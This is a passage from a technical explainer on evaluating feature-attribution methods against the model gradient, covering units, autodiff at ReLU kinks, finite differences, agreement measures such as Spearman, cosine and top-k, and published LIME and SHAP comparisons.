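The gradient of the probability p_c shrinks towards zero as p_c approaches 1, but the gradient of the log-odds need not. Adding the same g(x) to every logit also leaves the log-odds gradient unchanged. Lerma and Lucas generally prefer probabilities, but they concede that logits may work better for methods that suffer from vanishing gradients. They also suggest log p_c, whose gradient is the negative of the loss gradient when c is the correct class, but this gradient also vanishes near p_c = 1. Evaluators can compute the log-odds directly as z_c − log Σ exp(zₖ), with the sum over the other classes. For a model with a single sigmoid output, the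 logit already is the log-odds.

The candidate methods have to explain the same output that the evaluator uses for the reference gradient. In *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024), the results of gradient-based methods fluctuated significantly between logits and probabilities. A candidate that explains the logit could lose points against a probability reference because it explains a different output.

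### Units

Suppose x₃ in the running example, f(x) = 3x₁ + 2x₂ − x₃ at (0.1, 1, 3), is a length in millimetres, and we convert it to centimetres. Its value falls from 3 to 0.3, and its slope changes from −1 to −10 because one centimetre is ten millimetres. The gradient becomes (3, 2, −10), so x₃ moves from last to first in magnitude. Gradient × input is still (0.3, 2, −3) because the two factors of ten cancel.

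Potyka and colleagues' uniqueness theorem holds in either unit, but it determines the slopes only for a given choice of units. Ranking a slope per year of age against a slope per dollar of income therefore also requires deciding how many dollars to compare with a year.

The usual decision is to standardise, replacing each feature with its distance from the mean in standard deviations:

uᵢ = (xᵢ − μᵢ)/σᵢ, which gives ∂f/∂uᵢ = σᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ.

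If the standard deviations in the example were 0.1, 1 and 5, the standardised gradient would be (0.3, 2, −5). This gradient is the same whether x₃ was in millimetres or centimetres, but it depends on the dataset used to compute σ. A bank that computes σ from all its applicants may get a different ranking of the features from one that uses only mortgage applicants, even for the same model and applicant.

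Evaluators can also standardise without noticing. Many tabular models receive inputs that an earlier step has standardised, so differentiating with respect to the network's input gives ∂f/∂uᵢ. If the standardising step is part of the model, differentiating with respect to the model's input gives ∂f/∂xᵢ.

Standardising also affects gradient × input, because it moves the zero point. The product becomes (xᵢ − μᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ. With the average input (0, 1, 1), this gives (0.3, 0, −2), the SHAP values found earlier for that average. A change of scale alone doesn't affect gradient × input, but converting from Celsius to Fahrenheit does, because it also shifts the zero.

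The standard deviation is a reasonable default when nothing is known about the users. If the evaluator has picked a size of change hᵢ for each feature, as in the fourth test, hᵢ is the better unit because the reference, hᵢgᵢ, is then the predicted effect of a change that somebody cares about.

### Signs, colour channels and word vectors

Saliency, the oldest gradient method for deep networks, uses the absolute value of the gradient (*Sparks of Explainability*, 2025), which turns (3, 2, −1) into (3, 2, 1). The absolute values show which features the output is most sensitive to, but not whether an applicant should raise or lower x₃. Ancona and colleagues left saliency out of their comparison because it hides negative evidence.

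A colour pixel has three derivatives, for red, green and blue, but most evaluations need one number per pixel. The table shows four ways to reduce the three derivatives to one number, for two hypothetical pixels. The last column gives the change that each number describes, as predicted by the gradient.

| Reduction | Pixel A: (0.5, −0.4, 0.1) | Pixel B: (0.2, 0.2, 0.2) | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
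| Sum | 0.2 | 0.6 | Effect of raising all channels by one unit |
| Sum of absolute values | 1.0 | 0.6 | Largest effect if every channel may move by one unit |
| Largest absolute value | 0.5 | 0.2 | Largest effect if only one channel may move by one unit |
| Euclidean length | 0.65 | 0.35 | Largest effect of any colour change of length one |

Pixel B ranks first under the plain sum and second under the other three. The sum suits changes in brightness, and the Euclidean length suits changes in colour in any direction. The order of summing and taking absolute values also matters, since pixel A gets 1.0 if absolute values are taken first and 0.2 if they are taken after summing.

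A language model may represent each word, or piece of a word, by a vector of hundreds of numbers that have no meaning individually. Adding up their derivatives would give the effect of raising all those numbers together, which doesn't correspond to any change in the text. Two other ways to reduce the gradient to one number are easier to interpret. The Euclidean length of the gradient gives the largest effect of a small step in any direction. The dot product of the gradient with the word's vector estimates the effect of shrinking that vector to zero, and using it makes the reference identical to gradient × input. For a word with the vector (1, −2) and the gradient (2, 1), the length is about 2.2 and the dot product is 0.

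Some studies then combine the pixel attributions into a score for each object. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Beylier, Selder and colleagues, 2025) adds up the attributions of all the pixels in a video-game object, such as the paddle in Pong. A sum of absolute values tends to favour large objects. An average removes that advantage but can make a large object look unimportant when only one corner of it is critical.

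### Automatic differentiation at a kink

Libraries such as PyTorch and TensorFlow compute gradients by automatic differentiation. They treat the model as a sequence of simple operations with known derivatives and apply the chain rule from the output back to the input. For smooth operations, the result is exact apart from rounding. The method is also efficient. According to Kakade and Lee (2018) in *Provably Correct Automatic Subdifferentiation for Qualified Programs*, computing a whole gradient usually takes at most about five times as much computation as computing the output.

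ReLU has no derivative at zero, where its slope jumps from 0 to 1, and the libraries return 0 there by convention. Kakade and Lee show how this can go wrong with three ways of writing the function f(x) = x:

- x
- ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)
- 10x − 9(ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x))

The slope is 1 everywhere, but at x = 0 both libraries return 1 for the first program, 0 for the second and 10 for the third. A different convention would not solve the problem. Setting the derivative of ReLU at zero to ½ gives the correct slope for these three programs but the wrong one for ReLU(ReLU(x)) − ReLU(−x), which also equals x. *On the numerical reliability of nonsmooth autodiff* (2024) finds similar disagreements between two equivalent programs for the largest of four numbers. *On Correctness of Automatic Differentiation for Non-Differentiable Functions* (2020) reports that the libraries return infinity for the derivative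 of a square root at zero, so they get the wrong derivative for √(0 · x), which is always zero.

In theory a network almost never lands exactly on a kink, but rounding in computer arithmetic can put it there. In *Numerical influence of ReLU'(0) on backpropagation*, Bertoin, Gerchinovitz and colleagues (2021) drew 1,000 random sets of weights for a small network. They ran the network with each set on a dataset of handwritten digits, setting the derivative at zero first to 0 and then to 1. At 16-bit precision, the choice changed the result somewhere in the data for every set of weights. At 32 bits, the default in these libraries, it did so for 40% of them, and at 64 bits for none. At 32 bits the choice affected few batches of data, but the changes in them were large.

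Those derivatives were with respect to the weights, as in training, but attributions need derivatives with respect to the input. *On the Correctness of Automatic Differentiation for Neural Networks with Machine-Representable Parameters* (Lee, Park and Aiken, 2023) proves that, for networks with bias terms (constants added before each ReLU), automatic differentiation is never wrong where the network is differentiable in its parameters. This does not guarantee correct derivatives with respect to the input. With biases of zero, ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) is differentiable at x = 0 in x but not in the biases, so the theorem does not apply and automatic differentiation can still give the wrong slope.

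Inputs can also sit on a kink for reasons other than rounding. If black pixels enter an image network as zeros and the first layer has no biases, every ReLU in that layer whose receptive field is entirely black receives exactly zero. The library then returns a gradient of zero for pixels deep inside a black area, even if brightening one of them would change the output. Higher precision does not help, because these ReLU inputs are zero even in exact arithmetic.

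### Methods that alter the chain rule

Guided backpropagation, a popular way of making cleaner attribution maps, passes a signal backwards through the network as the gradient computation does, but changes the rule at each ReLU. As Nielsen and colleagues explain, the true gradient computation blocks the backward signal where the ReLU's input was negative. DeconvNet, an older method, blocks it where the signal itself is negative, and guided backpropagation blocks it in either case.

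A single feature is enough to see the damage. Let

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x)

at x = 1. The slope is 1 − 2 = −1. The signal arriving at the second ReLU is negative, so guided backpropagation and DeconvNet both discard that branch and return +1. They report that raising x raises the output, when it lowers it.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output value back layer by layer, giving each unit a share in proportion to its contribution, rather than starting from derivatives. Ancona and colleagues prove that one common version, ε-LRP, equals the input times a modified gradient, in which f(z)/z replaces the derivative f′(z) at each nonlinearity. For ReLU the two are equal, so ε-LRP reduces to gradient × input, which is not the gradient itself. For a sigmoid at z = 0.1, the derivative is 0.25 and f(z)/z is 5.2.

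These methods are easy to mistake for gradients in code. Ancona and colleagues implement ε-LRP in TensorFlow by registering a five-line substitute for the derivative of the nonlinearity. TensorFlow's ordinary gradient function then returns the modified gradient. An evaluator who inherits a model with the substitute still registered would get the wrong reference gradient and no error message.

### Models open only to queries

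Without access to a model's internals, an evaluator can estimate each derivative from two queries, one on either side of the input:

gᵢ ≈ [f(x with xᵢ + h) − f(x with xᵢ − h)] / 2h.

For a smooth model, the error of this central difference is about h²/6 times the third derivative. A one-sided difference uses f(x) in place of the second query, so it needs only one extra query per feature, but its error is about h/2 times the second derivative. Both errors shrink as the step h shrinks, but the error from rounding grows. If rounding changes each output by up to δ, the central estimate can be off by δ/h.

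The earlier anomaly detector, σ(x²), has a true slope of −0.2461 at x = −0.5. The last column below assumes a web interface that rounds probabilities to three decimals.

| Step h | One-sided | Central | Central, rounded outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.2226 | −0.2456 | −0.245 |
| 0.01 | −0.2438 | −0.2461 | −0.250 |
| 0.001 | −0.2459 | −0.2461 | 0 |

With rounded outputs, the largest step gives the best estimate and the smallest gives no information. It is safer to try several steps and choose a range where the estimate barely changes than to rely on a fixed step.

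Finite differences don't give a usable gradient for decision trees at any step size. *Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection* (2026), which looks for malicious circuits hidden in chips, computes "gradient attribution" for an ensemble of trees from one-sided differences with a step of 0.01. This takes five extra queries for five features and runs about seven times faster than SHAP. But the output of a tree ensemble is constant between thresholds, so the estimate is zero unless the step crosses one. If it does and the probability jumps by 0.2, the estimate is 20, and a step of 0.001 across the same threshold would give 200. For trees it makes more sense to report the change in output over a step of meaningful size, without dividing by the step. Potyka and colleagues suggest LIME here too.

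For images, two queries per pixel quickly become too many. Cai and Wunder (2023), in *On Gradient-like Explanation under a Black-box Setting*, change all the pixels at once, using random noise and its mirror image. With m noise vectors εₖ of standard deviation s, the estimate is

g ≈ (1/m) Σₖ εₖ [f(x + εₖ) − f(x − εₖ)] / 2s².

This converges to the gradient of the blurred model, as signed SmoothGrad does, so it is also defined for trees. The number of queries no longer depends on the number of pixels, but more pixels make the estimate noisier. For a roughly linear model with n features, the cosine similarity between the estimate and the true gradient (1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones) is about √(m/(m + n + 1)). With 100,000 pixels, 2,000 queries give about 0.1. Even 200,000 queries give only 0.7, and central differences would recover the gradient almost exactly with the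 same number. Cai and Wunder find that their explanations are similar in structure to those from actual gradients, but they average estimates along a path from a baseline, so they approximate Integrated Gradients.

Two studies from 2026 compare query-only gradient estimates with gradients from backpropagation, though for training networks rather than explaining them. *Hierarchical Zero-Order Optimization for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports a cosine similarity close to 1 for its own method on residual networks, even with 64 layers, but low similarity on plain convolutional networks. *An Educated Guess* (2026) finds that several estimators align far better than expected, given that they use orders of magnitude fewer queries than the layers have parameters. It attributes this to the estimators searching mainly in the few directions along which the data vary.

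This shortcut probably does not carry over to attributions. Input gradients in image networks often look like noise, and an estimator that searched only along the directions of natural images would miss any part of the gradient outside them. Evaluators can test this by running the estimator on an open model of a similar design, where they can also compute the true gradient.

### Checks before using the reference

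1. *Compute the gradient twice.* If the results differ by more than rounding, the model may still be in training mode, in which many networks switch off units at random.
2. *Add the same function, such as 5x₁, to every logit.* A reference for a softmax model's probability or log-odds stays the same. If it moves, the code is differentiating a single logit.
3. *Test a random direction.* Pick a vector v and compare Σ gᵢvᵢ with [f(x + hv) − f(x − hv)] / 2h, at 64-bit precision and for several small values of h. This takes two queries per step size, however many features there are, and a few directions are enough to expose most altered propagation rules. In the guided backpropagation example with v = 1, the two numbers are +1 and −1.
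4. *Recompute with the derivative of ReLU at zero set to 1 instead of 0.* Flag any input for which the reference changes, because it lies on a kink and may have no exact gradient.
5. *Put the candidates into the same form.* Gradients from candidate methods need the same units as the reference, and every attribution needs the same treatment of signs and the same reduction over channels or word vectors.
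6. *Count the zeros.* Set aside any input whose reference is zero for every feature, and report how many there were.

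## Measuring agreement with the reference

Once the reference and the candidates are in the same form, the evaluator has to choose an agreement measure, which can matter more than the choice of attribution method. In the running example, the reference is the gradient, g = (3, 2, −1), and the candidate is gradient × input, a = (0.3, 2, −3). Depending on the measure, this candidate gets the worst possible score, a middling one or a perfect one.

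### Measures for the top features

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, asked 25 data scientists when they consider two attributions to disagree. Most looked at which features rank highest (21), whether their signs match (19) and how they are ordered (18). Sixteen also checked the order of particular features, such as salary and credit score. All but one thought the numbers from different methods are not directly comparable. Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures, which Agarwal and colleagues used to score attributions against a reference.

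Four of the six metrics use only the top k features, those with the largest absolute values. We call this set T(g) for the reference and T(a) for the candidate.

- *Feature agreement* is |T(g) ∩ T(a)| / k, the share of top features that the two have in common.
- *Rank agreement* counts a shared feature only if it has the same position in both orderings.
- *Sign agreement* counts a shared feature only if it has the same sign in both.
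- *Signed rank agreement* requires the same position and the same sign.

| Running example | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Rank agreement | 0 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Sign agreement | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Signed rank agreement | 0 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

The top feature is x₁ in the gradient and x₃ in the candidate, so every measure gives 0 at k = 1. At k = 2 the sets are {x₁, x₂} and {x₂, x₃}. They share x₂, which is positive and ranked second in both. At k = 3 the sets are identical and all the signs match, but only x₂ has the same rank in both.

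Sign agreement also depends on which features rank in the top k. The candidate has every sign right but scores 0 at k = 1 because its top feature differs from the reference's. An evaluator who cares only about signs should set k to the number of features. *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (2024) similarly computes the percentage of mismatched signs first, then compares sizes only for the methods that pass a threshold.

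Small shifts in order can sharply lower rank agreement. If the reference order is A, B, C, D and the candidate order is E, A, B, C, feature agreement at k = 4 is 3/4 but rank agreement is 0, because E has moved A, B and C down one place. Rank-biased overlap is less sensitive to such shifts. It averages feature agreement over k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, with weights that shrink as k grows, so mistakes near the top lower the score most. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) uses it alongside the Jaccard index, which divides the number of shared features by the number that appear in either set. Like feature agreement, the Jaccard index ignores order within the top k, but it gives partial overlap a lower score. If two top-2 sets share one feature, the Jaccard index is 1/3, while feature agreement is 1/2.

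### Measures that use every feature

Spearman's rank correlation compares the positions of all n features. With no ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1)),

where dᵢ is the difference between feature i's two ranks. It runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. *Pairwise rank agreement* is the share of feature pairs that both attributions put in the same order, from 0 to 1.

Both require choosing between signed and absolute values. Krishna and colleagues specify absolute values for the top-k measures, but define pairwise agreement only by which feature is "more important". *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) ranks by absolute value. Ranking by signed value puts the most positive attribution first and the most negative last.

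| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Σ dᵢ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, either way | 1 | 2 | 3 | |
| Candidate, by magnitude | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 + 0 + 4 = 8 |
| Candidate, signs kept | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 + 1 + 0 = 2 |

Ranking the features by magnitude gives a Spearman correlation of 1 − 48/24 = −1, and the candidate orders none of the three pairs correctly. Ranking them by signed value gives 1 − 12/24 = 0.5, and only the pair x₁, x₂ is in the wrong order, so pairwise agreement is 2/3.

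Kendall's τ is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in opposite order, divided by the number of pairs. Without ties, it equals twice the pairwise agreement minus 1, so it adds no information beyond pairwise agreement. It does differ from Spearman's correlation. With ten features, for example, swapping five separate pairs of neighbours reverses five pairs, and so does moving the first feature to sixth place. Kendall's τ is 0.78 in both cases, but Spearman's correlation is 0.94 for the swaps and 0.82 for the long move, because it squares the differences in rank.

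The remaining measures use the values themselves.

*Cosine similarity* is Σ gᵢaᵢ / (‖g‖ ‖a‖). In the example, the numerator is 0.9 + 4 + 3 = 7.9 and the lengths are √14 ≈ 3.74 and √13.09 ≈ 3.62, which gives 0.58.

*Pearson correlation* is the cosine similarity after subtracting each vector's mean from its entries. The means are 1.33 and −0.23, and the result is 0.83. (Spearman is the same formula applied to ranks.)

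*Euclidean distance* is √Σ(gᵢ − aᵢ)², so lower is better. Here it is √(2.7² + 0² + 2²) = 3.36. If we read the attribution as a set of slopes, this distance is the largest error in the predicted rate of change over all directions in which the input could move.

### How the measure can reverse the verdict

Suppose that gradient × input competes with a faulty method that returns the gradient with every sign flipped, (−3, −2, 1).

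| Measure | Range | Gradient × input | Flipped gradient | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement, k = 2 | 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 1 | signs, sizes, order within the top k |
| Rank agreement, k = 2 | 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 1 | signs, sizes, near misses in position |
| Sign agreement, k = 3 | 0 to 1 | 1 | 0 | sizes, order within the top k |
| Signed rank agreement, k = 3 | 0 to 1 | 0.33 | 0 | sizes, near misses in position |
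| Spearman, by magnitude | −1 to 1 | −1 | 1 | signs, gaps between values |
| Spearman, signs kept | −1 to 1 | 0.5 | −1 | gaps between values, position of zero |
| Pairwise agreement, by magnitude | 0 to 1 | 0 | 1 | signs, gaps between values |
| Pairwise agreement, signs kept | 0 to 1 | 0.67 | 0 | gaps between values, position of zero |
| Cosine similarity | −1 to 1 | 0.58 | −1 | overall scale |
| Pearson correlation | −1 to 1 | 0.83 | −1 | overall scale, a constant added to every entry |
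| Euclidean distance | 0 upwards | 3.36 | 7.48 | nothing, but it mixes scale with direction |

Spearman correlation gives the flipped gradient a perfect score and gradient × input the worst one when computed on magnitudes, but the order reverses when the signs are kept. A report of "rank correlation with the gradient" is therefore incomplete unless it states which version was used, because that choice determines which method scores best.

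The same thing happens with trained networks. Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning*, trained 100 small networks on a breast cancer dataset with 30 features. For each network, they ranked the ten pairs of five attribution methods by similarity. The gradient and Integrated Gradients were the second most similar pair for every network by Euclidean distance, but typically the least similar by the overlap of their top eight features. A likely reason is that both methods produced small numbers on these networks, and two vectors of small numbers are close together even if they order the features differently.

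Measures can also give different results when researchers use them to validate another test. In *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)*, Park, Seo and colleagues (2024) propose a test that shifts inputs along the attributed direction, retrains the model and counts its errors. They checked it against the six measures of Krishna and colleagues, using the known coefficients of a simple model as the reference. On a dataset about adult incomes, the test's results correlated at 0.97 with feature agreement but only 0.15 with sign agreement.

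### Cosine or Pearson

Subtracting 4 from every entry of the gradient gives (−1, −2, −5). This vector's Pearson correlation with the gradient is 1, although the entries for x₁ and x₂ have the wrong sign. Its cosine similarity with the gradient is −0.10.

Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024) choose cosine for this reason in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*. They study attributions to training examples instead of input features, but the same argument applies. Pearson measures how well αaᵢ + β can fit the reference with both α and β free, while cosine fixes β at zero. They wanted to compare signed magnitudes, which also ruled out Spearman as their main measure, and they did not care about overall scale. When both vectors have length 1, the squared Euclidean distance is 2 minus twice the cosine, so these two measures rank candidates identically.

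For feature attributions, a zero means the feature has no effect, and a free β lets the candidate shift that zero. Cosine is therefore the better default when signed magnitudes matter. Pearson makes sense if a constant offset is only an artefact. Wei and colleagues found such an offset in one version of their reference. It varied during training and made the cosine similarities very noisy. For their main results, they used a version with the mean subtracted.

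Many evaluators take absolute values before computing either measure. In the running example, this lowers Pearson from 0.83 to −0.99 but leaves cosine at 0.58, because each attribution has the same sign as its reference value. Without negative entries, cosine can't fall below 0, so even unrelated attributions can look fairly similar.

Random vectors in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so their cosine similarity is close to 0. *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* argues that this makes cosine unsuitable, but it is a weak reason to prefer Pearson correlation, which is the cosine of the mean-centered vectors and also approaches 0 for random vectors as the number of features grows. A chance level near 0 is even useful, because it makes a cosine of 0.3 over 100,000 pixels very unlikely to be an accident. The objection is still a good reason not to call 0.3 poor without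 considering the number of features.

### Very different vectors with the same score

*Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025) criticises the six measures of Krishna and colleagues using a two-feature linear model. The model's coefficients, and therefore its gradient, are (0.7, 0.3). Any attribution that gives both features positive values, with the larger value for the first, has the right order and signs, so it gets full marks. The measures are symmetric, so the scores also stay the same if we replace the model's coefficients with others that have the same order and signs. Rawal and colleagues give (0.99, 0.01), (0.99, 0.98) and (0.02, 0.01) as examples, and call the result "absurd". In the table, these three vectors are attributions for the original model.

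| Attribution | Top-k, rank and sign measures | Cosine | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.99, 0.01) | 1 | 0.923 | 0.41 |
| (0.99, 0.98) | 1 | 0.930 | 0.74 |
| (0.02, 0.01) | 1 | 0.998 | 0.74 |

The first attribution makes x₁ 99 times as important as x₂, and the second makes them nearly equal. The true ratio is about 2.3. Cosine similarity penalizes both errors, but by nearly the same amount. Its highest score is for (0.02, 0.01), which has nearly the right ratio but understates both slopes by a factor of at least 30. Pearson correlation is not useful here, because with two features it can only be 1, −1 or undefined.

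Rank measures are weakest with two features, because there are only eight combinations of order and signs. With ten features there are about 3.7 billion, so a method is much less likely to get a perfect score by luck. Rank measures ignore magnitudes however many features there are. Whether this matters depends on the reader. Most of the data scientists Krishna and colleagues interviewed would ignore the magnitudes anyway.

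Rawal and colleagues also object that every input gets the same reference. The reference is the same because the model is linear, and no agreement measure could change that. Their alternative uses no reference and measures how well the top features predict the model's output.

### Choosing k

The data scientists in the interviews typically looked at the top 5 to 10 features. For a criminal-justice dataset with seven features, Krishna and colleagues used k = 5. Any two sets of five features chosen from seven share at least three, so feature agreement could not fall below 0.6. For n features, the minimum is (2k − n)/k whenever k is more than half of n.

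On that dataset, rank agreement and signed rank agreement fell as k rose, because more features had to be in exactly the right place. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2023), in *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods*, point out that overlap, by contrast, generally increases as k approaches the number of words in a sentence, so a fixed k favours short sentences. A fixed k can also include only one of two words with almost equal scores, or include a word with a negligible score.

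Kamp and colleagues instead let k vary. They count the peaks in each attribution, meaning words that score higher than both neighbours and above the sentence average. This gave about 4.5 words per sentence for a version of SHAP and 7.3 for Integrated Gradients. The gradient and the query-based methods had the highest agreement with other methods when k was fixed, but lost that advantage when k varied. The approach needs features in a natural sequence, which the columns of a credit application don't have. Their measure also has an unusual range, since two methods that share no words score 0.5.

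Agarwal and colleagues compute the area under the curve of scores against k, which avoids picking a single k. They say they use every possible k, but the published scores suggest a narrower range. On a credit dataset with 23 features, their random attribution has a feature agreement of 0.149, which fits an average over k = 1 to 6. The average over all 23 values would be about 0.52. Anyone who reports such an average should state the largest k.

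### Ties and entries near zero

Rank and sign measures give each negligible entry as much influence as a large one. For example, if the reference is (3, 0.001, −0.002, 0.003) and the candidate is (3, −0.003, 0.002, 0.001), only the first feature matters in both, and their cosine similarity is almost exactly 1. But sign agreement over all four features is 0.5, and by magnitude, pairwise agreement is 0.5 and Spearman correlation is 0.2.

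The evaluator can fix this by setting a tolerance and treating anything smaller as zero. For the reference, a natural tolerance is the smallest predicted effect, hᵢgᵢ, that users would care about. For candidates in other units, a small fraction of the largest entry is enough. Random sampling is another source of near-ties, because two features may swap places from one run to the next. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) uses repeated runs to determine which pairs of features an attribution method can reliably tell apart. The evaluator can count the other pairs as tied.

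Ties then need consistent treatment:

- *Top-k sets.* Sorting functions often break ties by column order, so an attribution of all zeros would "select" the first k columns. Breaking ties at random and averaging over several draws avoids this.
- *Signs.* *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats zero as a third sign, which matches only another zero.
- *Spearman.* Tied features should share their average rank, and the evaluator should compute the Pearson correlation of the ranks, because the short formula is no longer exact.
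- *Pairwise agreement.* As Krishna and colleagues define it, a tie counts as "feature i is not more important than feature j". Against a tied reference, the candidate (2, 1) therefore scores 0 and (1, 2) scores 1, so renumbering the columns changes the result. Kendall's τ with a correction for ties, which *MCIR* (2026) uses, does not have this problem.

Cosine similarity is undefined if either vector is all zeros, and Pearson and Spearman correlations are undefined if all the entries in either vector are equal. Software may return an error, a missing value or 0 in these cases, and an average that includes these zeros will be too low.

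### Averaging over inputs or pooling them

Krishna, Agarwal and Müller and their colleagues all compute a score for each input and then average. The alternative is to join the attributions for all inputs into two long vectors and compute one score. The results can be completely different. Suppose that there are two inputs with two features each:

| | Reference | Candidate | Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
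| Input 1 | (10, 9) | (9, 10) | −1 |
| Input 2 | (1, 2) | (2, 1) | −1 |
| Pooled | (10, 9, 1, 2) | (9, 10, 2, 1) | 0.97 |

The candidate puts the features in the wrong order for both inputs. The pooled correlation is high only because the candidate's scores, like the exact gradients, are larger for the first input than for the second. Matching that difference should not earn a method a high score when the goal is to explain individual predictions.

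Averaging, by contrast, gives every input the same weight, even a saturated one whose gradient is tiny and may be mostly rounding error. Pooling is reasonable when the aim is to predict changes in output across a whole dataset, since inputs with steep slopes should then count for more. Otherwise averaging is better, if the evaluator also reports the spread across inputs. In the criminal-justice experiment, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations on multiple inputs, which an average alone could hide.

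### Matching the measure to the use

Suppose a lender gives every rejected applicant four reasons. These need to be the right four and point in the right direction, so sign agreement with k = 4 fits. If the order of the reasons matters too, rank-biased overlap is a better addition than rank agreement. A data scientist who wants to know whether salary outweighs credit score needs pairwise agreement on those two features, by magnitude. Someone who goes through the whole list to decide which features to investigate needs Spearman or Kendall, also by magnitude.

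For predicting the effects of small changes, cosine similarity is the best default. If the candidate is meant to estimate the slopes themselves, as SmoothGrad and LIME fitted to feature values are, Euclidean distance is stricter because it also penalises errors in overall size. Dividing the distance by the length of the reference makes it easier to interpret, because an attribution of all zeros then scores 1. Gradient × input scores 0.90 in the running example, barely better than all zeros, because it isn't meant to estimate slopes.

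Shifting a fine-grained heatmap by one pixel can ruin its pixel-by-pixel scores even though it looks the same to a person. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* therefore compares image attributions by structural similarity, a measure of local patterns. *The Generalizability of Explanations* (2023) uses the overlap of the top 25% of pixels as one of its measures.

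Müller and colleagues advise against relying on top-k overlap or Euclidean distance alone without a specific reason to prefer one. Reporting one measure of each kind takes little extra computation because the attributions are already available. The evaluator should choose both measures, k, the treatment of signs and the tolerance before seeing the methods' scores.

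## What published comparisons with the gradient found

Potyka et al. and Agarwal et al. both scored popular attribution methods by their agreement with the gradient, mostly on logistic regression models. In both comparisons, LIME scores nearly perfectly, while SHAP often scores little better than random numbers. Most of this gap arises because the two methods are designed to measure different things.

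### Logistic regression as a test bed

A logistic regression model with two classes computes the probability

p = σ(w₀ + Σ wᵢxᵢ),

where σ is the logistic function and the coefficients wᵢ are fixed numbers learned in training. Its gradient is

∂p/∂xᵢ = p(1 − p) wᵢ.

The factor p(1 − p) is positive and the same for every feature, so the gradient points in the same direction as the coefficient vector for every banknote, and only its length varies. The four features have coefficients −10.240, −7.508, −7.001 and 0.284. At the first banknote in the test set of Potyka and colleagues, the gradient is (−0.536, −0.393, −0.366, 0.015), which is about 0.052 times the coefficients.

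An evaluator can therefore take the reference directly from the model's coefficients. Using them instead of the gradient changes measures that depend on overall size, such as Euclidean distance, but not ranks, signs or cosine similarities. The gradient's own score also has to be perfect, so a value of 1.000 in its row confirms that the code works but does not show whether the gradient is a good explanation.

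### Which methods recover the coefficients

Potyka and colleagues trained logistic regression models on three datasets with continuous features: 1,372 genuine and forged banknotes, 569 breast tumours and 768 women tested for diabetes. They compared the gradient with LIME, SHAP and SILO. SILO fits a linear model to training examples near the input, using a random forest to decide which examples are near. They computed the Spearman correlation between the attribution and the coefficients for each test input, then averaged the correlations.

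| Dataset | Features | Gradient | LIME | SILO | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 8 | 1.000 | 0.976 | 0.989 | 0.166 |
| Banknotes | 4 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.975 | −0.073 |
| Breast tumours | 30 | 1.000 | 0.986 | 0.378 | 0.272 |

LIME's errors are small. With eight features, swapping one pair of neighbours in the ranking lowers the correlation to 0.976. LIME makes such a swap for the first patient in the diabetes test set, between age and a diabetes feature, whose coefficients are 1.078 and 1.254.

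SILO's low score on the tumours probably comes from correlated features. A tumour cell's radius, perimeter and area nearly determine one another, so a linear model fitted to real cells can give one of them too much weight and compensate with another. For the first tumour in the test set, SILO gives mean perimeter 0.661 and mean area −0.953, although both have positive coefficients of similar size. LIME avoids this because it creates its own altered copies, in which the radius can change while the area stays the same.

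Agarwal and colleagues ran a larger comparison in OpenXAI. It has one synthetic and seven real datasets, with between 768 and 102,209 rows in the real ones, and a logistic regression model and a neural network trained on each. For logistic regression the coefficients are the reference, and the scores are the six measures that Krishna and colleagues proposed. The tables report averages over 1,000 test inputs, though the smaller datasets can't supply that many. (The diabetes data, which both comparisons use, have 768 rows, and only a fifth of them are for testing.)

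The HELOC dataset contains 9,871 applications by homeowners for a line of credit, each with 23 financial features. The model predicts whether the applicant will repay within two years and is right 72% of the time.

| Method | Pairwise agreement | Feature agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| LIME | 0.923 | 0.910 |
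| SHAP | 0.603 | 0.195 |
| Gradient × input | 0.599 | 0.205 |
| Random | 0.500 | 0.149 |

The top three methods score 1.000 on the other four measures as well. LIME puts about 20 of the 253 feature pairs in the wrong order. SHAP and gradient × input score only slightly above the random attribution, even though gradient × input starts from the exact gradient.

Agarwal and colleagues use settings that help LIME match the gradient. They sample altered copies close to the input and keep continuous features continuous instead of grouping their values into ranges. LIME then fits a linear model to feature values in a small neighbourhood, which estimates slopes. Potyka and colleagues cite a proof that, for a linear model, LIME's expected coefficients are proportional to the partial derivatives. A high score for LIME was therefore predictable, though it is good evidence that the sampling worked.

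### Why SHAP and gradient × input score low

As in the three-term linear example, gradient × input multiplies each coefficient by the feature's value, and SHAP multiplies it by the feature's difference from a baseline. A feature with a large coefficient can therefore correctly receive a small attribution.

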